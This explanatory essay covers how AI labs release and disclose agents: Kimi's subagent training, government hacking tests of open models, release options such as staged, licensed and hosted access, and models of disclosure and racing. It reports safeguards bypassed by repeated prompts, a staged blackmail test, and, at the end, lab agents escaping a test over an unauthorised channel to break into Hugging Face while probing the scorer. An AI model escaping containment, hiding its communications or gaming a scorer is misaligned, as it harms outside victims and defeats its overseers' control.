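Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures how well the team did the task. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating subagents, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything itself. But it could also earn that reward by creating many subagents with no useful work, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so only $r_{\text{perf}}$ counted by the end of training.

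Moonshot also limited the time a team could take, measured in what it calls critical steps:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

In this formula, $T$ is the number of stages in the task, $S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number subagent $i$ takes. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 40. The stage then has 41 critical steps, although the agents took 63 steps in all. If the orchestrator had divided the same work evenly, the stage would have had about 22.

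On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the team of agents scored 78.4% and a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. But a single agent that cleared its working memory when it filled up scored 74.9%, so much of the gain may come from keeping each agent's memory short. The team was also 3 to 4.5 times faster on a test of broad web searches.

### What Moonshot released and what it tested

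Moonshot published the parameters of the finished model. The download is 595 GB, according to the software developer Simon Willison, and comes under a slightly modified permissive open-source licence. Because the subagents are copies of the same model, one download supplies both the manager and the subagents, but a recipient still needs software to run them together. Moonshot AI's product page, *Kimi K2.5*, says the model can direct up to 100 subagents across 1,500 steps and calls the feature a research preview.

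Outsiders know less about how to train such a model than about how to run one. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. The technical report does explain the method, including the reward, but describes the tasks used to train the orchestrator only in general terms.

The report's main evaluations measure how capable K2.5 is. They include CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find a known flaw in real software from a short description. K2.5 scored 41.3, compared with 50.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model. The report presents this as a sign that K2.5 is useful for security work. The same ability could also help an attacker, but the main evaluations don't include the kind of worst-case fine-tuning OpenAI tried.

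The CyberGym score is also for K2.5 working alone. Moonshot's results for the team cover searching the web, downloading files, reading many documents and writing long texts, so they don't show whether 100 subagents would find more flaws than one. A lab that publishes a model trained to run a team should test it as a team, because that is how people will use it.

### Kimi K3 before its parameters came out

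Moonshot made Kimi K3, the successor, available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of K3's hacking abilities. Eight months earlier, CAISI had evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking only after its parameters were published.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested K3 on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached step 11. A separate test used 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models gained it for an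 average of 20 flaws. K3's safeguards didn't block any of these attempts.

The simulated network had no defenders, and K3 wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so one success in ten doesn't mean that it could break into a well-protected company. But the agencies didn't try to find K3's upper limit. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they describe no attempt to train it further or run it as a team. K3's scores are therefore a better guide to what an ordinary user could do with it than to what a well-funded attacker could.

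Moonshot released the parameters anyway, TechInformed reports. The assessment gave defenders at most a few days' warning, though that is better than learning of the danger afterwards. Governments can also lose the benefit of a quick test by delaying publication of the results. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but that the results stayed unpublished for months while CAISI's parent department hesitated.

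### DeepSeek's testing record

DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released the open model V3.2 in December 2025. Critics complained that it had published no safety tests with the model. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them, but people who download a model can't rely on results they haven't seen.

Outsiders have since supplied some of the missing information. Moonshot tested V3.2 on CyberGym, where it scored 17.3, less than half of K2.5's score. AISI tested a later model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused hacking tasks, but a few repeated attempts got around the refusals. V4-Pro was about as good at short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier, but did worse on the simulated company network.

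These tests cover only cybersecurity. They also don't replace testing by the developer, who can delay a release or change a model before anyone has a copy.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the lag between open and closed models by finding when the best closed models first reached an open model's score. Estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from three to ten months.

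| Who measured it | Ability | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading open models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading open models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Cybersecurity | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

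The general figures come from an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI puts the average gap in 2026 at eight points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The cybersecurity figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and AISI's post come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap has widened again since the summer.

AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. If the lag stayed between four and seven months, open models would match them between August and November. AISI cautions that it can't predict from its results whether this will happen. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't try to maximize their performance. An attacker who fine-tunes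 an open model might not have to wait as long.

If a lab's model is no better than existing open models, even after worst-case fine-tuning, the lab can use these measurements to argue that its release adds little. It can't make the same argument by pointing to a stronger closed model, because that model's owner can still monitor users and shut off access. Open models lag behind closed ones partly because the leading companies keep their best parameters private, and the lag would disappear immediately if one of those companies published its newest model.

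An open model can be dangerous even if it is less capable than the best closed models. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, the leading open model on its cybersecurity index, turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each cost about $1,000. Patches usually help defenders, but attackers can also use them to find the flaws being fixed. If an open model can turn a patch into an attack within days, Firefox users are in danger even if closed models are much better.

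Open models can be much cheaper to run, too. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek, the weaker model, for the price of one with Claude. Repeated attempts only help if the weaker model sometimes completes the task, and many failed attempts on a real network would probably alert its owner.

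### The cases for and against open parameters

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models will be too risky to release openly, at least at first. They accept that openness helps outsiders find faults, speeds up useful research and spreads control over AI more widely. But they think labs can often get much of this benefit in other ways, for example by giving researchers access to a model without handing over its parameters. They also want labs to assess how others might fine-tune a model for misuse before they release it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss two years later.

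The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, was more favourable to openness in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open parameters at the time or to rule out restrictions in the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and be ready to act.

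Both reports say that the answer depends on what a model can do. They differ mainly on what should happen while the evidence is poor. Seger and colleagues want the developer to examine the risk before a release, while the NTIA wanted the government to have evidence of risk before a restriction. The NTIA's approach protects against rules based on speculation, which could heavily burden researchers and small companies. However, if the government acts only after seeing harm, it can't take back the parameters that caused it, though it can stop the next release.

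Newer evidence strengthens the cases both for and against releasing parameters. AISI's tests show open models gaining abilities that were mostly hypothetical in 2023. But AISI values open models because organisations can run them privately, adapt them and rely on them without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw them. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also needs the parameters.

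The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Unlike Hugging Face, most organisations that attackers target don't have engineers skilled enough to put a new model to work in an emergency.

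The case for openness is much stronger for game-playing agents. Even the most malicious fine-tuning of KataGo would only produce a program that wins at Go. A worst-case test is worth doing when agents' actions can have effects outside the game, such as when they write messages, run software or direct other agents that can do these things.

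## Forms of release between everything and nothing

A lab that considers its agents too dangerous to release to everyone can still let outsiders check much of its work. It can release the agents later, in stages, under a licence, to selected people, or only through its own servers, and labs often combine these options. It can also choose different options for the environment, the code and the parameters.

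### Full release and harmless substitutes

After a full release, anyone can rerun the work and look for faults in it, but the lab can't stop people from misusing it or undo the release. Some security researchers who publish risky tools in full try to reduce the harm by publishing a defence at the same time. The company Endgame did this with an environment in which an agent learns to alter malicious programs until a detector no longer recognises them. In Elastic's 2019 post *Why we release our security research*, Endgame's researchers say they disclosed the best defence they knew along with the attack. They also recommend inviting people with no stake in a release to debate the worst case before publication.

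The detector in Endgame's environment resembled commercial products but didn't copy any. An attacker would have needed to do a lot of extra work to beat a real product, and had easier ways to get past one. ReBeL's Liar's Dice code similarly let outsiders test the method where success does little harm. A substitute like this stops people who can run a program but can't adapt it. It fails if the program is easy to adapt, and outsiders still can't check the result that drew attention to the project.

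### Research-only licences and delays

A research-only licence lets anyone download the work but forbids some uses. For example, Meta's *Code World Model License* allows research, development, education and analysis if the user isn't mainly seeking commercial advantage or payment. Outsiders can check as much of the work as they could after a full release.

Such a licence mostly stops companies, because they are easy to identify and could lose money in court. It does little against someone who cheats at online poker under a false name, because the lab would have to notice the breach and find out who was responsible. It can also deter useful work. A security company that wants to test the agents may not be sure whether its testing counts as commercial.

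A lab can also set a date and publish everything then. Everyone eventually gets access and can check every claim, but until then outsiders have to trust the lab. The delay helps only if somebody uses the time, for instance to warn poker sites or fix a vulnerability. It fails if another group publishes something equivalent first, as Facebook did when DeepMind kept its Go parameters private.

### GPT-2's staged release

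In a staged release, a lab publishes in steps and watches for misuse between them. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its text-generating model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, impersonate others or write phishing messages. In February it published a small version with 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

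Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and gave several research groups early access to larger versions. The groups studied how convincing readers found the text, whether extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda, and how well software could detect its output. Meanwhile, two computer scientists from Brown University rebuilt the model themselves. In August they published their 1.5-billion-parameter version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

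When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also concluded that people found the model's text convincing, that extremists could adapt the model, and that its output was difficult to detect. The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the staged release worked. Criminals may not have found GPT-2 useful enough, or they may have used it without anyone noticing, since readers can't tell which program wrote a fake review or phishing message. By November, the version from Brown had been public for over two months, so releasing the full model probably added little risk.

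Endgame's researchers had mixed feelings about OpenAI's decision in February to withhold GPT-2. They understood the demand for release, because outsiders with the model can expose a lab that has overtrained it and shown only its best results. But they thought it reasonable to keep GPT-2 from unskilled attackers, even though governments could rebuild it. They proposed that researchers submit models they consider dangerous for review. If the reviewers agreed, they would publish a report that included ways to reduce the harm.

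A lab could stage the release of a game-playing agent by publishing early checkpoints before the final one, but early checkpoints may not reveal the most worrying behaviour. In hide-and-seek, for example, box riding appeared only late in training. Early checkpoints would also help anyone training an adversary against the final agent, as they helped the team that attacked KataGo.

A lab can also publish the environment first and decide about the agents later. Other labs can then test their own agents in it, and critics can examine its rules, without anyone receiving a strong agent. This works less well when training is cheap, because outsiders can soon produce agents of their own.

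### Access on request: how Meta released Cicero

With access on request, people apply for the files and the lab decides who gets them. Meta used this option for part of Cicero, its Diplomacy program, in November 2022.

Meta released most of Cicero's code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. Its tools for displaying games and connecting agents to the website webDiplomacy have a separate open-source licence. It released the parameters under CC-BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Meta also encrypted the parameter files, and users had to email for a password, according to the copy of its instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*.

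Meta also published records of Cicero's games against people, but included only conversations with players who had agreed. It asked players for consent after the experiment, when it told them they had been playing with a program. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues also deposited the data for the figures and tables of *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy* in a public archive.

Meta withheld the human training data, about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* explains that players may have revealed personal details in their messages, and that people can sometimes extract training text from a language model. That risk also applies to the parameters Meta released. To reduce it, webDiplomacy used software to remove identifying details before giving Meta the messages. The software missed nothing in 100 games that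 people had also redacted by hand, but outsiders can't repeat this check without the original messages.

In the same supplement, the team considers whether people could use Cicero's methods to manipulate others, for example to cheat them out of money, and calls for more research before anyone uses the technology outside games. This concern may explain the password, although the public code already contained most of the method.

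When Meta announced *CICERO*, it said it was open-sourcing "the code and models" and invited researchers to submit proposals for access to the data. On the project page, however, it told readers to "request access to the model". The parameters also came with a ban on commercial use, which the usual definition of open source does not allow, so only the code was open source.

### Which of Meta's claims could outsiders check?

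Outsiders could read the published conversations, and Park and colleagues used them to dispute Meta's claim that Cicero was largely honest. But the records left out players who hadn't agreed to publication, so they weren't enough to calculate how often Cicero misled people across all 40 games.

People with the parameters could run new games and measure this for themselves. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other places. The people knew a program was taking part. Before each round of negotiation, they recorded the moves they planned, and the team logged Cicero's plans directly from the program. The team could then compare what each side planned, said and did.

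A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 places, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. The result supports Meta's claim that Cicero plays well, but less strongly than the number of wins suggests. For each of the seven countries, Cicero also finished with more territory on average than the people who played that country.

Cicero was less persuasive than people. Human players adopted 10.9% of the moves it suggested that they weren't already planning, compared with 21.1% of such suggestions from other people. This may be partly because players suspected they were talking to a program. In another 180 games, copies of Cicero played only each other, with different levels of communication. The best form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, the points that decide the game, while playing France instead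 of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero therefore seems to win mostly through its choice of moves.

The results made Cicero look more honest than Park and colleagues' examples did. The team's software flagged broken promises in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. These rates are rough, because only about half of the flagged messages in a test sample actually contained broken promises. The software also missed betrayals of a general alliance, but it estimated how often promises were broken, which the published conversations couldn't show.

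The team also tested whether Cicero could pass as human, as Meta had reported it did in games where players weren't told about it. In the new games, players' guesses about which opponents were bots had an F-score of 0.81 by the end. An F-score combines the share of bots that players found with the share of their accusations that were correct, and 1 is perfect. But about two-thirds of each person's opponents were bots, so a player who accused everyone would have scored nearly 0.8. The result is weak evidence that people could recognise Cicero, and it doesn't test Meta's claim, which was about players who had no warning.

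Outsiders could also check some of the training by repeating the reinforcement-learning stage from the released starting models. This needs no human data, although Meta's command for it specifies 256 graphics chips. Without Meta's permission, they couldn't retrain the language model on the original messages or test how its behaviour depended on them. Wongkamjan and colleagues did get permission, and they thank Meta for access to more than 40,000 games.

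### Did Cicero's password hold?

The password appears to have leaked. An outside project's public instructions included what the project presented as the password. If it works, people can decrypt the files without applying to Meta.

The licence also weakened the barrier. CC-BY-NC 4.0 lets people share the material for non-commercial purposes, so an approved applicant can legally give the decrypted files to someone Meta would have refused. Meta's instructions also refer to a single password. If every applicant received the same one, Meta couldn't tell from a leaked copy who had leaked it.

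For at least one enthusiast, hardware was a bigger obstacle than the password. In February 2023, the operator of webDiplomacy wrote in the forum thread *Bots are broken tonight* about trying to run Cicero. One of Cicero's developers had said that it needed 56 graphics chips, and it didn't fit on the operator's 8-gigabyte card. After an upgrade, an unmodified Cicero just fitted into memory and began to write messages. The operator wasn't a typical applicant, though, because the website had supplied Meta's training data.

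The arrangement also confused people. In the forum thread *Requesting Key for Cicero?* from December 2022, a site contributor told a player that Meta hadn't made Cicero public. The player replied that anyone could ask for the key and that he had done so.

The leak is unlikely to cause much harm, because Cicero's planner works only on a Diplomacy board. The parameters may also be less distinctive than they were in 2022. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues) presents software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiation, without extra training. These models may not play as well as Cicero, but someone who wants a program that negotiates now has alternatives.

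A lab that shares more dangerous material on request would need stronger terms to protect it. The lab could check who each applicant is, give each one a separately marked copy, and forbid them to pass it on. Even then, one careless recipient could make the material available to everyone.

### Hosted use and the Mythos Preview programme

With hosted use, the parameters stay on the lab's servers. Users send requests and receive the agent's answers or moves, so the lab keeps the control it would lose by publishing the files. Researchers can test how the agent behaves but usually can't inspect its internals. Approved users can still misuse their access or lose their passwords, and people can record the agent's play to train an imitator.

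Hosting also costs money for as long as it lasts. In December 2022, the Cicero team wrote on Reddit, as MetaAI_Official, that Meta had no plans to host the program for the public because it was a research project, and suggested that people run their own copy. If a lab hosts an agent and later shuts it down, outsiders can no longer repeat experiments on it.

In 2026 Anthropic combined hosted use with vetting. Its Mythos Preview programme gave selected organisations access to a model with strong hacking abilities, to use for defence. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to be let in, and that the company had just expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. Anthropic was also offering these users an upgrade to the newer Mythos 5.

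The public got a related model, Claude Fable 5. It blocks some risky requests about cybersecurity and biology, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers them instead. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company had chosen cautious settings and that some legitimate security work might also go to the older model. OpenAI was similarly giving vetted security researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions.

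Critics can reasonably object that AI companies now influence which defenders succeed. A security firm that can use Mythos may find flaws and build products that its competitors can't. Anthropic also earns money from the model, so it has a commercial reason to prefer some customers. Large organisations can lobby for access more easily than a small hospital that needs the same protection.

The alternatives have drawbacks too. Publishing the parameters would give the model to attackers as well as hospitals, while giving nobody access would leave defenders less time to prepare. Anthropic could address part of the complaint by publishing its criteria and reserving places for organisations that can't pay. In June it was still working on a formal programme for deciding who gets Mythos 5, and had given no date for it.

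### A paper alone

A lab can also publish only a paper, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. Readers can examine the argument and try to rebuild the program, but they can't test the original agent. Withholding the code and parameters keeps the program only from people who can't rebuild it, and there are fewer of them as coding agents improve.

The table shows what usually happens to each part under these options. A lab can publish a paper with any of them.

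| Option | Environment | Training code | Parameters | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Public | Public | Public | The lab can't take it back |
| Harmless substitute | Public for another task | Public for another task | Public for another task, or withheld | Someone adapts the method |
| Research-only licence | Public, with limits on use | Public, with limits on use | Public, with limits on use | Users ignore the terms |
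| Delay | Public later | Public later | Public later | Someone else publishes first |
| Staged release | Often public early | Public early or late | Weaker versions first | Early versions hide later dangers |
| Access on request | Often public | Often public | For approved applicants | A recipient leaks the files |
| Hosted use | Stays with the lab | Stays with the lab | Stay with the lab | Users misuse or copy the agent |
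| Paper alone | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Outsiders rebuild the work |

### When does a delay beat vetted access?

The invented example of twenty groups that misuse a program can help compare delayed release with vetted access. In that example, releasing the code immediately adds $700,000 of harm ($100,000 a month for seven months).

If the lab waits six months to release the code, the groups have it working after seven months, one month sooner than if they had rebuilt it, which adds $100,000 in harm. If the lab instead gives the code only to vetted researchers and there is a 10% chance that it leaks immediately, the expected added harm is 10% of $700,000, or $70,000, so vetted access is slightly safer. If the chance of a leak is 30%, the expected harm rises to $210,000 and the delay is safer. The two options are equally safe when the chance of a leak is one in seven, about 14%.

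That limit is easy to reach. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the code immediately, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and about 30% with 35. A lab that approves every plausible applicant may therefore do worse than one that waits six months and gives the code to everyone.

The answer changes with the five extra groups in the example, which could never rebuild the program themselves. Over the program's three useful years, they do $25,000 of harm a month for 35 months if it is released immediately, and still for 29 months if the release is delayed by six months.

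| Option | Expected added harm from the twenty groups | With the five others included |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | $700,000 | $1,575,000 |
| Six-month delay | $100,000 | $825,000 |
| Vetted access, 10% chance of a leak | $70,000 | $157,500 |
| Vetted access, 30% chance of a leak | $210,000 | $472,500 |

With all 25 groups, vetted access is safer than the delay even at a 30% chance of a leak. A delay mainly works against people who would have got the program even without a release, while vetting can also keep out those who would never otherwise have got it.

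These figures count only harm. A delayed release lets anyone check the work after six months, but vetted access never does. If the lab vets researchers for six months and then publishes, it gets the benefits of both options, but also both risks. With a 10% chance of an immediate leak, the expected harm is 10% of $700,000 plus 90% of the $100,000 from the twenty groups, or $160,000. This is more than from either option alone, but far less than from an immediate release.

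### Watching and withdrawing a release

A lab that restricts access should search public code sites for its passwords and copies of its files. It should also look for harm where it would appear, such as by asking poker sites about new kinds of cheating after releasing a poker program, or asking people who investigate break-ins after releasing a network-attack agent. The lab also needs a contact point for reporting faults and someone to answer the reports. Meta last changed Cicero's code in April 2023, less than five months after announcing Cicero, and later archived the repository.

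The lab should also look for modified versions of its agents and repeat its worst-case tests on the strongest. If somebody publishes an equally good independent copy, restrictions on the original protect much less, and the lab can consider loosening them so that more people can check its work.

A lab can turn off a hosted agent at once, but it can't recall files that people have downloaded. By September 2024, users had made 157 copies, or forks, of Cicero's code on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms. If Meta deleted its own version, those copies would remain. Meta could encrypt its parameter files again with a new password, but this wouldn't affect anyone who already had them. Meta also couldn't cancel the licence for people who kept to its terms, because CC-BY-NC 4.0 is irrevocable.

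Withdrawal can still reduce harm if it happens quickly. In the invented example, each of the twenty groups adds $35,000 of harm if it gets the code at the start. If the lab withdraws the code after only four groups have downloaded it, and none of the four shares it, the release adds $140,000 of harm instead of $700,000. If one of them posts a copy where the other sixteen can find it, most of that reduction is lost.

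## How much a lab should say about what its systems can do

A lab that keeps its agents on its own servers can still tell people what the agents can do. This is called capability disclosure, and it costs far less than hosting the agents for outsiders. But the lab can't take the information back, and rivals and criminals will read it along with the people it was meant to warn.

### Five levels of detail

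Suppose a lab has trained a team of agents to break into company networks. It could stop at any of the five levels of disclosure below. The example and its numbers are invented.

| What the lab tells | Example | Who gains most | Who might lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The capability exists | "Our agents can take over a simulated company network" | Defenders who thought this was years away | Victims, if the news starts new attack projects |
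| 2. How well the lab measured it | Success in three of ten attempts, with no defenders, at $90 each | Governments and critics | The lab, because rivals learn where it stands |
| 3. How testers drew it out | The instructions, the tools, how the agents divided the work | Outside testers | Victims of people who use the same tricks on a public model |
| 4. How the lab trained it | Reward, tasks, settings | Researchers and rival labs | Victims of groups that can afford the training run |
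| 5. The system itself | The parameters | Anyone with the hardware | Victims of people who could never have built it |

The third level, which testers call elicitation, can be riskier to disclose than the fourth. Repeating a training run takes money and skill, whereas better instructions may improve every copy of an open model at once, for free. For Pluribus, however, the fourth level gave away more than the third because training was so cheap.

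A score also means little unless the lab explains how its testers elicited it. The tests of gpt-oss and Kimi K2.5 showed that removing refusals or changing how an agent manages its memory can greatly raise a score. A lab can say how many attempts its testers made, which tools they used and whether they removed refusals, without publishing the instructions that worked.

With hide-and-seek, OpenAI could tell readers nearly everything at the first four levels without putting anyone at risk.

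### Who acts on an announcement?

Even the first level can change what people do. Someone deciding whether to start a project can compare its cost $C$ with the value of success $V$ and the chance of success $p$. The project is worth starting if

$$pV > C$$

Suppose a rival lab could spend $10 million on a training method that it thinks has a 20% chance of producing agents worth $30 million. It expects to get back $6 million, so it doesn't try. Then another lab announces that it has such agents. The rival raises its estimate to 80%, expects to get back $24 million and starts work, although it has learned nothing about the method.

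The same announcement can persuade a bank that might be attacked to protect itself. If the bank sees a 5% chance of an attack that would cost it $10 million, it won't spend $1 million on prevention, but it will if the announcement raises its estimate to 50%.

An early announcement helps most when defenders can act on it faster than attackers can build the system. If no defence exists, as with the cloned voices that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, a bank can't buy protection and only rival labs respond to the news. Rivals may hear it anyway from staff who change jobs, and then a lab that stays silent mostly keeps the public uninformed.

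Announcements also let customers, regulators and a lab's own employees hold it to its claims about a system's abilities and safeguards, and let outsiders look for mistakes. This requires at least the second level of disclosure, because nobody can check a bare statement that a model is dangerous.

A bare statement of what a system can do can also be good advertising for it. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that some AI researchers dismissed OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. After Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) noted that the company had never formally planned a general release. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that within two weeks both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released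 their most powerful models yet and filed to sell shares.

The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show that the warnings were false, since a sincere company and a cynical one could both have done these things in the same fortnight. Measurements that outsiders can check would help to tell the two apart, so the suspicion that the warnings were publicity is a reason for labs to say more at the second level.

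### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom looked at the longer-term effects of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. He expects more openness to do good overall in the short term, because more people can use existing results.

Bostrom is more worried about the period just before somebody builds very advanced AI. A developer that is well ahead can slow down for safety without losing its lead. If it has published its code and science, others will be close behind, and any precaution that takes time may let them overtake it. He thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is probably good in the long term too, but that openness about code, science and "possibly" capabilities could make the race tighter.

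*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first, and $s$ is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, $1 - e$ if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number $e$ measures how much a team minds losing.

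Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with one ahead by $\ell$. To overtake, the team behind must choose a safety level just under $s - \ell$, where $s$ is the leader's. Its expected payoff would then be about $s - \ell$. If it lets the leader win, it can expect $s(1-e)$. It has no reason to overtake as long as

$$s - \ell \le s(1-e), \quad\text{or}\quad s \le \ell / e$$

The leader can therefore be only as safe as its lead allows. With $e = 1$ and a lead of 0.3, it can choose a safety level of 0.3. If it publishes its methods and the lead shrinks to 0.1, it has to cut safety to 0.1. Bostrom worries about this at the fourth and fifth levels.

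Information about capabilities can be harmful too. If two teams' capabilities are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the average lead is about 0.17. Average safety is also about 0.17 when both teams know both capabilities. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each does best by choosing a safety level of 0.25. Knowing the capabilities makes the race safer when the lead is above 0.25, but smaller leads are more common, and teams cut more corners when they know the race is close.

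The model includes no government, and its teams can't make agreements, so it leaves out two of the main reasons for publishing what systems can do. Lawmakers need to know about an ability before they can regulate it, and labs that agree on a limit need to know whether the others are keeping to it. The result is therefore a warning about publishing measurements that only rivals will act on.

Bostrom adds that the answer depends partly on whose interests count. People alive today benefit more if advanced AI arrives soon. For future generations, a delay of a few years matters much less than whether its arrival goes well.

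### What three labs say and do

OpenAI's 2018 Charter said that the company published most of its AI research. The company expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. OpenAI has since stopped publishing most details of how it trains its best models. Its *AI progress and recommendations* still argues that leading labs should share safety research and what they learn about new risks.

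In 2026 OpenAI has said more about dangers than about methods. In August it disclosed that it couldn't rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was also rewriting those rules, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally doesn't publish work on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. In 2022 it also kept the first version of Claude for safety research, and it began offering Claude to the public once other companies' public models had nearly caught up. The company does publish long reports on what its models can do and how they misbehave, so it discloses a lot at the first two levels and little at the fourth. Keeping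 its methods private also protects its products, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason matters to the company.

Google DeepMind's policy is known mainly from former employees. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers said the company had become reluctant to release papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals. Although an embargo on methods might slow down a dangerous project, withholding an unflattering comparison leaves customers less well informed without stopping any attacker.

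DeepMind still publishes research and offers funding for outside work. *A Fable about the future of power*, a June 2026 issue of the newsletter Transformer, mentions a new DeepMind paper on how AI might progress from human-level to superhuman ability, and reports that the company was offering $10 million for research on multi-agent systems. The paper and the funding help outside researchers but reveal little about what DeepMind's own strongest agents can do.

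### Safety findings that stay inside

Labs also keep back some safety research, which is harder to justify on Bostrom's argument. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that the company did more safety work than people thought but hadn't published most of it. Often the reason is probably that writing a paper takes weeks and many results are too minor to be worth the time.

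Labs also have self-interested reasons to withhold information. A safety method can be a selling point, and a bad finding can make the lab that reports it look worse than one that never checked. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in a staged test. Many news stories treated this as a fault of Claude's, although Anthropic then found similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found a similar motive among makers of self-driving cars, which were reluctant to share crash data partly because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

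When a lab withholds a useful safety method, others waste time rediscovering it or build stronger models without it. But some safety research also makes models more capable. Training on human ratings began partly as a way to make language models follow people's wishes, and it helped turn them into profitable chatbots. Research on safeguards can also produce a list of ways to bypass them. A lab could share such work with other labs first, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but outsiders would have to trust that the labs were sharing it.

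### The attack on Hugging Face

When a company's agents cause an incident, that company knows the most about it but also has the strongest reasons to say little. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. About six weeks after the attack, OpenAI, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research published detailed reports.

About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the attack, according to METR's figures in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the agents built their own message board. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

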